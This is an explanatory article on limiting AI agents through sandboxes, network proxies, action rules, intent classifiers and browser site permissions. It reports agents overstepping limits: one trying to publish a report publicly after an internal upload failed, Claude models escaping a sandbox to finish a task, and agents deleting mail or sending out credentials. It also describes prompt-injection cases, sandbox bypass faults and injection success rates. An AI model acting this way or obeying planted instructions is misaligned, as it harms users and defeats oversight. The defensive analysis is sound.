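# Restricting where an AI agent may act and what it may do

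## What is the difference between limiting where an agent acts and limiting what it does?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account. It works through a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run programs on a developer's machine. Browser agents open pages, fill in forms and press buttons, often on websites where the user has already logged in. Because an agent acts with the user's access, a bad choice can delete files, leak a document or spend money. Developers set limits to reduce this risk. Some limits restrict the places an agent can reach, and some restrict the types of action it may take. Others use a second model to judge whether a particular action fits what the user wanted.

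### The loop and the software around it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, often called the harness, first assembles a text that contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. Each entry names a tool and its arguments, which are the details a call has to fill in. The arguments for Codex's command-line tool include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model responds to this text with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool,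 appends the output to the text and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text requesting an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and other software carries out the request or refuses it. Every restriction that can actually stop an action applies between the request and its execution. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, argue that agents commonly merge two decisions that security systems keep separate: which action to take and whether anyone has authorised it. They would treat every call from the model as an untrusted request. Pirch and colleagues make the same point by comparing the model to a user whom an operating system does not trust, and the harness to the kernel, the core program that controls access to files and devices.

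An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not email anyone outside the company", is weaker than a limit enforced by software because it only makes some tool calls less likely. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

### Three kinds of restriction

An environment restriction limits which files, networks, machines, accounts or websites an agent can reach. It is usually a sandbox, an isolated place to run code with enforced limits on files, processes and network access. Each check is based on little more than a destination or a path. When a program in the sandbox opens a connection, for example, the network filter receives the host name. It applies the same limit to the agent's commands and to any programs those commands start.

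An action rule is a fixed rule that allows a type of action, blocks it or requires approval for it, regardless of why the agent is taking the action. The rule is checked against the tool call, so it can depend on the tool's name and, in finer rules, the arguments. "Run the tests without asking" and "ask before sending mail" are both action rules.

An intent classifier is a model that judges whether an action, or a user's purpose, should be allowed. To judge an action, it receives the user's request and the proposed tool call, and decides whether the request authorizes the call. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, which weighs the user's intent, the environment, a security policy and the likely impact of the action.

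The two kinds of limit also apply at different times. Anthropic's *Permission modes* distinguishes the settings that control whether Claude asks before an action from the sandbox, which limits what the action can reach once it runs.

Real products don't always separate the two kinds of limit. In Claude Code, a rule for the web-fetching tool can name a domain, so it limits both an action (fetching) and a place (the domain). Claude Code also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of allowed or denied hosts. OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers, a sandbox mode that sets what commands can technically do and an approval policy that sets when the agent must ask. But the approval policy can require the agent to ask before it leaves the sandbox or uses the network. Such cases are best sorted by the information each check uses. A filter that uses only the host name is an environment restriction,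 regardless of where it appears in the settings.

### A report on its way to the wrong address

Suppose a user writes, "Send the quarterly report to Maria Keller in finance." The agent searches the user's contacts, finds two Kellers and picks Marta, who works for an outside supplier. It then requests a call to the mail tool with the report attached and Marta's address as the recipient.

A site allowlist limits where an agent acts by permitting the sites on it and refusing all others. Suppose an agent is meant to email a report to Maria but addresses it to Marta. The company's mail service must be on the list for the agent to send any reports, and the agent connects to that same service for either recipient because the address travels inside the message. The allowlist therefore lets the wrong message through, and taking the mail service off the list would block the right one too. Anthropic's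 *How we contain Claude across products* describes a real leak with this structure, through a domain that the product needed in order to work, and concludes that allowing a domain grants every function reachable through it. Pirch and colleagues suggest filters that also limit which accounts an agent may contact on a messaging service. Such a filter would help with the message to Marta, but only because it checks the recipient as well as the host, which in effect limits what the agent does.

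The effect of a rule on sending mail depends on how much of the call it covers. Allowing all sending lets the report out, while refusing all sending protects the report but makes the task fail. Asking before sending shows Marta's address to the user, who may not read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, but a rate that high also suggests that users often approve by reflex. A rule that permits only company addresses would stop this message, but it wouldn't if Marta worked at the company.

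Tighter rules restrict who can receive a message. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, work through a very similar task, in which an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application requires that the text come from a step that selects the public fields, that the address come from a designated directory lookup, and that the agent make at most one attempt. When the agent calls the mail tool, the checker compares the actual recipient with the stored address and refuses any other. It also refuses a second attempt, even if the first one failed. Labelling the text as safe to share would not have been enough because, as they write, "A Public summary can still be sent to the wrong person." *Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on controlling the flow of data through agents, has a simpler rule that the recipient of an email must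 be the one named in the original task. Suresh and Gao check where the address came from, and refuse a recipient supported only by untrusted text, such as a document the agent retrieved.

A directory rule would catch Marta's address if the lookup is for Maria Keller in finance and the directory is right. If the directory is wrong, the checker will enforce the wrong address. The check on origins might well miss Marta's address, because it is designed to catch addresses planted by an attacker, and nobody planted this one. If the policy's author marked the user's contacts as a trusted source, the address passes. More generally, somebody has to define a correct recipient before the task begins, which is reasonable for a quarterly report but much less so for arbitrary user requests.

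An intent classifier doesn't need a rule for this particular errand. It can compare the words "Maria Keller in finance" with a call addressed to Marta Keller at a supplier, and a capable model should detect that neither the name nor the company matches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier is meant to block this, because the user may have meant a different job and the one chosen may have belonged to someone else. In a case study in *RePolicy* (2026), a user asks for help setting up a colleague with a database, and the agent emails the credentials to an outside address. The applicable policy requires clear authorisation both for sending the credentials and for the recipient.

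The example is harder if Marta is a colleague whose address is a string of initials and digits at the company's own domain. The classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes tool results to keep planted instructions from reaching it. The classifier therefore has the address but not the contact entry it came from, and cannot tell whether the agent looked up the right address, looked up the wrong one, or invented it. Anthropic accepts this loss of information in exchange for resistance to attack. In this case, the classifier might allow Marta's address or block Maria's.

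### Lists, fixed checks and the two ways of being wrong

An allowlist permits only what is on it, while a blocklist permits everything except what is on it. Leaving a harmless site off an allowlist interrupts the agent's work if it needs that site, whereas leaving a harmful one off a blocklist lets the agent reach something it should not. Many products combine the two. For example, the network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, so someone decides the cases that neither list covers.

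Lists and action rules are fixed checks, which always give the same answer for the same input. An intent classifier is probabilistic. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, note that a language model can return different results for the same input even at settings meant to prevent this, because of numerical effects and the way servers group requests into batches. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning that it can weigh things no one could put in a rule but offers few guarantees. However, a fixed check with poor contents can be wrong every time, as the site allowlist in the example is about Marta. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend combining fixed controls with defences that reason about the case at hand.

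Two numbers describe how often a check goes wrong. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 reports, 10 of them to a wrong address, and a classifier stops 8 of those 10 along with 20 of the 990 correct ones. Its false-negative rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and its false-positive rate is 20 in 990, or about 2%. Correct reports are so much more common that they still make up 20 of the 28 it stopped, so even a low false-positive rate can annoy people. Fixed checks have these rates too. On this task, the site allowlist has a false-negative rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%, and a ban on all mail has the reverse. Some developers instead report recall, the share of dangerous actions caught, which is 100% minus the false-negative rate. Trębacz and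 colleagues report a recall of 90.3% on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their instructions, so their reviewer missed 9.7% of them.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons. An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident inside Anthropic, the company's agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An agent can also make an honest mistake, as with the two Kellers, or when it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the agent handles, such as a web page or a file, to divert it from the user's task. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for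 misalignment.

In all four cases, the user is innocent. Anthropic elsewhere adds misuse by the user, whether malicious or careless, which an intent classifier is less able to catch. If an employee deliberately tells the agent to send the report to a competitor, the action matches the request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code, and in 24 of 25 runs the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the user, comparing the agent's actions with the user's wishes revealed nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would hold in such a case. It has since designed the classifier never to approve certain categories of action, including sending secrets outside, even when the user asks. This narrows the gap between the classifier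 and those limits by making the classifier behave a little more like a fixed rule.

Limits on where an agent can act, by contrast, work the same way whatever causes the failure. If credentials are never put in a sandbox, they can't be stolen from it, whoever or whatever tries. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. An agent with full use of a mailbox could send anything in it to anyone. If the agent can only save drafts, the worst it can do is write a bad draft. An intent classifier makes a harmful email less likely to be sent, but it doesn't change the worst case, because it might miss the most harmful one.

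Four tests apply to any restriction. The first is coverage, meaning which dangerous actions the check examines. Shivakumar and colleagues note that their monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy leaves out. The second is resistance to circumvention. Pirch and colleagues warn that a limit on one channel achieves little if an attacker can get the same effect through another. The third is how much useful work the restriction prevents. Without this test, the ban on all mail would come out best. Suresh and Gao measure how many ordinary tasks an agent still completes as well as how many attacks succeed. The fourth is whether the restriction works better or worse as agents improve. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intent, which should make for better classifiers. Anthropic has found that more capable agents make fewer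 mistakes but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

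## How do sandboxes and network limits confine an agent, and what do they leave open?

When an agent runs a command, the operating system starts a process. To open a file or a network connection, that process must send the kernel a request known as a system call. Sandboxes refuse some of these requests, whichever program makes them. Checks inside the agent's own software cover less. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) quotes guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA that "application-level controls are insufficient", because an application can't monitor what happens after it hands control to another program.

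### Limits on files

By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing more than reading. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys, unless the user blocks them. Broad read access is convenient because compilers and libraries are scattered across a machine, but it means that preventing leaks depends mostly on the network limits.

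The sandbox also protects some files inside the project folder. It refuses writes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and extensions, and to scripts that run automatically when someone opens a terminal or uses git, the version-control program. A command that could edit these files could give itself more access in the next session. Checks on file paths are also easy to get wrong, because a link inside an allowed folder can point outside it. Anthropic warns that software must follow a link to its real location before comparing that location with the allowed folders.

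Operators can make a folder read-only, which suits an agent that only reviews code. But Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that project folders often contain passwords and keys, so an agent can still leak secrets from a folder it can't change. Operators can also use an overlay, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer so the user can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

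### Processes and virtual machines

A sandbox also has to separate the agent's processes from everything else on the machine. For this, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and the open-source tool bubblewrap on Linux. A container is a larger package that gives programs their own view of the files, running processes and network. Programs confined in any of these ways still share a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let them out.

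gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, adds a barrier in front of the kernel. It answers most system calls itself, so an attacker would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic puts the cost at roughly nothing for pure calculation and about double the time for simple system calls. Programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

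A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host computer. VMs used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, which runs very small ones, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Among commercial providers, E2B runs agents' code in Firecracker VMs and Modal uses gVisor. Anthropic rates the isolation of both technologies as excellent when they are set up correctly, but says a VM isn't automatically the safer choice, because its security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices.

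Even the strongest barrier doesn't confine tools that run outside it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when it's on, it covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. Hiding a folder from shell commands therefore doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the built-in sandbox isn't enough by itself for unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a VM or a standalone version of the sandbox.

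A sandbox can also fail to start. Claude Code then runs commands without one by default, though users can set it to quit instead. By contrast, the software in *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, tests the limits before the agent starts and discards the attempt if a required test fails.

### A proxy for outgoing traffic

Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from connecting directly to the network. On Linux, it runs them in a separate network space with no connection to the user's network. Commands connect instead through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on their behalf. The proxy checks the requested host name against lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user or the auto-mode classifier usually decides whether to allow it, but under a strict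 setting the proxy refuses the connection. For an allowed name, the proxy looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine.

Tools that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host. This inconveniences developers, but it's the right way to fail because it keeps those tools from getting unfiltered network access.

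Most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy doesn't decrypt it by default, so it can't distinguish page requests from file uploads. The proxy also relies on the host name the command supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might be able to disguise its real destination. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but programs in the sandbox then have to accept that proxy's certificate.

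File limits and network limits depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read. An agent with unrestricted file access could alter something that runs outside the sandbox and reach the network that way.

### Credentials kept outside

Agents often need a token, a string of characters that works like a password, to use a code repository or an online service. The safest arrangement lets the agent use the token without holding it. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder for the token, so a command that printed all its secrets would print placeholders. When the command sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy replaces it with the real token, but only for hosts the user has allowed. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this.

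Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved tokens out of the agent's reach in its hosted service for long-running agents. Originally, the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the tokens, so an attacker could steal one just by persuading the model to read its own environment. The attacker could then use it to start new sessions without the original limits. Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but limiting them means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and such guesses go out of date as models improve. For custom tools, Anthropic now keeps tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them and makes the call for the agent. Similarly, the firewall in the cloud company Vercel's sandbox adds credentials as requests leave, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

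Hiding a token from the agent prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse the access during its session, because a proxy that adds a valid token to every request also adds it to harmful ones. The web version of Claude Code deals with this for git by having its proxy check each request before attaching the real token. For example, the proxy confirms that the agent is sending code to the branch chosen for the task.

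### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these parts differently in three products. Its chat website, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses the operating system's sandbox on the developer's machine. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a local VM.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code, sandbox on | Claude Cowork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
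| Exposed to the agent's code | Files in the current session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved hosts | The folder the user shares, approved hosts |
| Protected | The user's computer | Files outside the project (from changes), hosts nobody approved | The rest of the computer, including stored credentials |
| Left to the user | Very little | Judging commands and exceptions | Choosing what to share |

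The temporary container exposes the least because it has no access to the user's files and keeps nothing after the session, but these restrictions also limit what the agent can do. Most of Anthropic's security work on the container went into protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

Claude Code is useful because it works on the developer's real files. Anthropic first relied on developers to approve writes, commands and network access, since they can usually read a command and tell what it will do. When users stopped paying attention to the approval prompts, Anthropic added a sandbox, and the number of prompts then fell by 84%. But a process outside the sandbox still decides whether to sandbox each command, and an injected instruction or a tired user can get that process to run a command outside it.

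Cowork's users are less likely to understand a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the VM, and no component could grant an exception. The VM also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop to the host computer, because Cowork was unusable whenever the VM failed to start. It says this had minimal effect on security, since the VM still confines the code the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but the VM now covers less of the product. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, and treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

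### Splitting a task into stages

All three designs put one boundary around the work, even when parts of it need very different access. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Text planted in the untrusted content can then direct the agent to send out the private data. A single sandbox can't separate the three if the task needs them all. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that lets a developer split the task instead.

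Suppose an agent has to read supplier invoices and enter the totals in an online accounting system. One stage could read the invoices without network access and pass the totals to a second stage, which could reach the accounting system but not the invoices. If an invoice contains planted instructions, the stage that reads it can't send anything over the network.

Each stage in Sandlock is a separate group of processes with its own limits, and the stages exchange data through a pipe, a one-way channel that the kernel provides. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads a private file and the second converts the text to capitals. An attacker who takes over the second stage still can't open the private folder and has only the text that came through the pipe.

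The kernel enforces the rules that a developer can fix in advance, such as which folders a stage may read. A supervising program handles decisions that depend on run-time information, such as the address a command is about to contact, and refuses any request it can't check safely. The developer can also tighten the limits partway through, for example by removing network access once a package is installed and its tests begin.

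Speed matters because splitting a task means starting more sandboxes, and an agent may already run dozens of commands a minute. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and about 44 times as long in Docker, a widely used container system. The limits also worked as the policy required in all ten of their checks. In one, a stage without permission for a private folder couldn't read it, although a neighbouring stage could. None of the checks involved anyone trying to break out. Sandlock shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small VM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

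Sandlock controls what a stage can do, but not what it writes into the pipe, so a hijacked first stage could still pass on a false total or text meant to mislead the next stage. The developer also has to divide the task safely, and Sandlock doesn't check whether they have.

Many agents would need to be redesigned before this could help them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. If the same model reads the invoice and then writes the commands for the stage with network access, text planted in it can influence those commands however well the processes are separated.

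### Harm inside the boundary

An agent needs access to the files it works on, and it can damage them without leaving its sandbox. Cowork's VM protects the rest of the computer from a hijacked agent, but the agent could still ruin the folder the user shared. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent edit files but not delete them, though a bad edit can be as harmful as a deletion. Sandlock can hold back a command's changes to files until the developer's software accepts or discards them, but it can't take back a request that has already gone out over the network.

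Programs outside a sandbox may also trust files that an agent wrote inside it. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security found this weakness in four popular coding tools. A sandbox also doesn't stop the model provider from receiving whatever Claude reads, as Anthropic points out.

Pirch and colleagues tested how much a sandbox prevents in practice by trying five attacks on four open-source agents. The attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as stored credentials and the agent's own code. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Nanobot resisted all five when its optional sandbox was switched on. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed to stop one attack because their developers had made minor mistakes in applying the protection.

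None of the four agents stopped an attacker from reading another user's data or from using the agent to message outsiders. NemoClaw was the only one that blocked requests to arbitrary web pages, but it still sent the unauthorised messages, presumably because its network filter had to allow the chat service it used.

### What a permitted destination allows

Even a strict allowlist has to include some services with many functions. *Permission Denied* blocks all traffic except to a fixed list of 205 domains and the services that run the agent's model, which the agent can't work without.

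Cowork also depends on Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the company's services. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could exploit this dependence. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the demonstration came two days after Cowork's preview opened. Anthropic describes what appears to be the same case, in which the agent sent a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because Anthropic's own domain was on its list of allowed destinations.

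This leak led Anthropic to treat each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, because allowing the domain had unintentionally allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix is a new proxy inside the VM that passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that VM, so a request on behalf of another account fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put this check inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program. But a proxy there is presumably easier to tamper with than the two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms that operate outside the VM's kernel. Only those two would survive if the agent gained full control of the VM.

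Outsiders had already pointed out the weakness behind the leak, which Anthropic presents as a risk it had missed. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), researchers first detected the weakness in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the problem without fixing it.

The session check works well for a service that Anthropic runs, because Anthropic issues the tokens, but it doesn't cover the other domains on a user's list. A code-hosting site, for example, accepts uploads to a stranger's repository as well as to the user's own. The git proxy in Claude Code's web version fills this gap only for git traffic. Sandlock's rules are more general. They can specify the type of request and the page as well as the host, so a developer could allow downloads from a site and refuse uploads. For encrypted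 traffic, this again requires a proxy that decrypts it. Someone also has to know each service well enough to write the rules.

Even if a sandbox lets an agent connect only to approved servers, one of those servers may relay data to an unapproved one. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR found such a path out of Vercel's sandbox. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited it and said Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

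### Mature software and custom proxies

Another lesson Anthropic draws is that the established isolation software held while its own additions failed. Unlike the proxy that enforced Cowork's allowlist, the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter for system calls) had faced years of attacks before anyone used them for agents.

Several other faults fit this pattern, including two in Claude Code's network filter that SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes. In one, a setting meant to block all traffic allowed all of it instead. Anthropic fixed it in November 2025, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity as low. That rating seems too low for anyone who relied on the setting. The researcher Aonan Guan pointed out that a team relying on it had no way to know its sandbox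 was effectively off, although one test connection before the agent started would have revealed the fault.

In the other fault, the filter could approve one host while the command connected to a different one. This lasted from the sandbox's general release in October 2025 until Anthropic fixed it at the end of March 2026. Anthropic also received reports of three flaws in how Claude Code starts up, which, like the earlier faults, were in code Anthropic had written. Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a stranger's code could run before the user had agreed.

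The Cowork leak, however, supports the lesson less well than Anthropic suggests. The proxy checked the destination, as Anthropic had designed it to. Mature software would probably have avoided the two faults in the filter, but Squid, a proxy in use since the 1990s, would have let the same files through if given the same list. The mistake was in the policy, and Anthropic corrected it by writing more custom code.

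The hypervisor's record doesn't prove that it is strong, because attackers tend to take the easiest route and don't need to break out of a VM while data can leave through an approved domain. As companies close the easier routes, the hypervisor and other mature components will probably face more determined attempts. Some of these will probably come from agents, since Anthropic has already seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Building on established software is still sensible, because a company that writes its own hypervisor would almost certainly do worse. But the evidence so far suggests spending most of the review effort on the allowlist, the proxy and the start-up code, and finding out which functions and accounts a domain exposes before adding it to the allowlist.

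## How well do website lists and site permissions protect a browser agent?

A browser agent usually starts with access to every account the user is logged in to, whereas an operator can run a coding agent in a sandbox that holds no passwords or tokens. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, uses those logins to read pages, click, type and fill in forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, this lets Claude work in internal dashboards and supplier portals that it can't reach any other way. The website receives the agent's clicks as part of the user's session and generally can't distinguish them from the user's clicks.

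Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes how the password manager 1Password can fill in a login without the model receiving the password. As with a coding agent's hidden tokens, this prevents theft of the password but not misuse of the account. Any damage happens on other companies' servers, and isolating the user's computer does little to prevent it, so developers mostly limit which websites the agent can use.

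### Blocked categories and permission for each site

The simplest limit is to block whole categories of websites. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content when it began testing its Claude for Chrome extension with 1,000 users in August 2025. Financial sites are risky because of what an agent could do there, while the other two categories are presumably risky at least partly because of what their pages might contain.

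Anthropic has since loosened the list. According to its current safety page, Claude can't open adult sites or known piracy sites but asks for permission before accessing financial sites. Anthropic's troubleshooting page still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites that may be blocked by default. The safety page is probably more current, because it treats financial sites separately, but a user who reads only the troubleshooting page would expect more protection than the extension gives.

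Blocking a bank's website stops the agent from reading the account or acting in it. If a permission prompt is used instead, both protections end once the user agrees. Anthropic separately prohibits Claude from making purchases and trades, so the user's approval mainly exposes information. That can still lead to a serious leak. The safety page gives an example of an attack that uses hidden text containing instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in a document.

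Anthropic also says it has probably missed some sites in the blocked categories, and it asks users to report them. For example, the list would not block a small lender that nobody has classified. Even a complete list of banks would not protect financial information stored elsewhere, such as statements in an email inbox or salary details in an employer's portal.

Companies can use an allowlist instead. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) date this control and company blocklists to December 2025. For organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the extension is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, it can't open any site until the administrator allows some sites or changes the policy.

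Per-site permission leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of the manual mode. In the older side panel, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use, and it must ask again before visiting any others. In the newer panel, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once or allow everything on the site. Even with lasting permission for a site, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic warns that, apart from these actions, Claude may take unintended actions anywhere on the site.

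A user who wants help with one reply might give the agent lasting access to the whole mailbox. The newer panel also defaults to the equivalent of Claude Code's auto mode instead of manual approval, so the user sees fewer approval prompts. For most people on that panel, the mode's classifier probably now provides much of the protection that site prompts provided during the pilot.

### Chrome's limits for a single task

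Google has designed a narrower limit, called an agent origin set, for the Gemini-based agent built into Chrome (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). An origin is roughly a website's address, made up of the protocol, host name and port. Browsers have long stopped pages on one origin from reading another origin's data. An agent can defeat this separation without breaking any browser rule, because it can read a page on one site and type what it learned into another.

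Under Google's design, the model that plans the task proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides which are relevant and sorts them into two sets for that session, read-only and read-writable. The agent can read from both sets but can click and type only on read-writable origins. Chrome doesn't show the model any content from outside these sets, including embedded frames from other origins, which often carry advertisements.

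Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe site could be read-only and the grocery site read-writable. If an attacker planted instructions in the recipe to open the user's bank, the agent couldn't follow them unless the gating function accepted a bank as relevant to grocery shopping. The agent also couldn't follow instructions to post the user's address in the recipe site's comments, because it couldn't type there. But planted instructions could still lead the agent to order the wrong goods, since the task requires it to read one site and act on the other.

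The browser enforces these sets, but a model helps decide which origins they include. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, this model judges whether the visit is relevant. It is a variant of the model that Google uses to check the agent's actions, and it never receives the text of web pages, so an attacker can't use a page to instruct it directly. An attacker who has misled the planning model might still get that model to propose a site that sounds relevant. Google also adds a fixed check to stop the agent from leaking private information by putting it into a web address and visiting that address. Chrome lets the agent use an address that the model wrote only if the address is already known and public.

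The first release simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable set. Parker said this was because Google couldn't get the balance right before seeing how the limits affected real tasks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes limiting the agent to relevant origins so that a hijacked agent can't act on unrelated sites where the user is logged in, but it doesn't mention separate sets for reading and writing.

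This protects the accounts a task doesn't need better than a category list does. An agent ordering groceries could not reach the user's bank, mailbox or medical records, and nobody would first have to classify those sites as sensitive. How often it works is unknown. VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison of AI companies' published safety tests found no prompt-injection results from Google.

### Untrusted text on trusted sites

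An approved website can contain text from anyone, and webmail is the clearest case. In November 2025 Anthropic gave the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains invisible instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address. An agent that followed them could find and send the messages without leaving the mail site, so a list of approved websites would not stop it.

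A simpler attack worked in Anthropic's tests before the pilot. An email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. Site permissions didn't prevent this, because the user had good reason to let Claude use the mail site.

Webmail has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta on one site, so restricting which sites an agent can use cannot separate them. The leak through Anthropic's own approved domain had a similar cause.

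Code-hosting sites have a similar problem. On GitHub, strangers can post bug reports and comments on a public project, while the maintainer's login may also give access to private projects. An agent that summarises new bug reports has to read these strangers' text. If Chrome made the site read-only for that task, instructions planted in a report or comment couldn't get the agent to publish the private code there. If the user also asked the agent to answer the reports, it would need permission to post, and the protection would be lost.

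Parker names advertisements and customer reviews as two ways for an attacker to reach the agent. Chrome's origin sets protect better against attacks in advertisements. An advertisement often loads in a frame from another origin, and Chrome can withhold that frame from the model. A review usually comes from the shop's own origin, along with the price and the product description.

Anthropic advises users to start with sites they trust and to avoid sites with content from unknown people. Taken literally, this advice rules out email. But in September 2025, Anthropic improved Claude's ability to navigate Gmail, GitHub, Slack, Google Docs and Google Calendar, all of which can display text written by other people. Users can hardly follow the advice and also use the extension on these sites.

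It also makes the more practical recommendation to run the extension in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to banking, health or government accounts. An incomplete blocklist or a careless approval then can't expose those accounts, because the agent has no logged-in session to use. But if the task requires access to a mailbox, that mailbox is still exposed.

### What the attack tests measured

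Anthropic has published several tests of how often planted instructions succeed against Claude in a browser.

| Test | Attacks | Model | Before added safeguards | With safeguards | What the safeguards were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Claude, version not given | 23.6% | 11.2% | The pilot's new measures together |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6%, then 1.4% | Launch safeguards, then improved ones |
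| July 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | Content probes and an action classifier |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | Content probes from November 2025 |
| August 2026 | The same | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% | Current probes and an action classifier |
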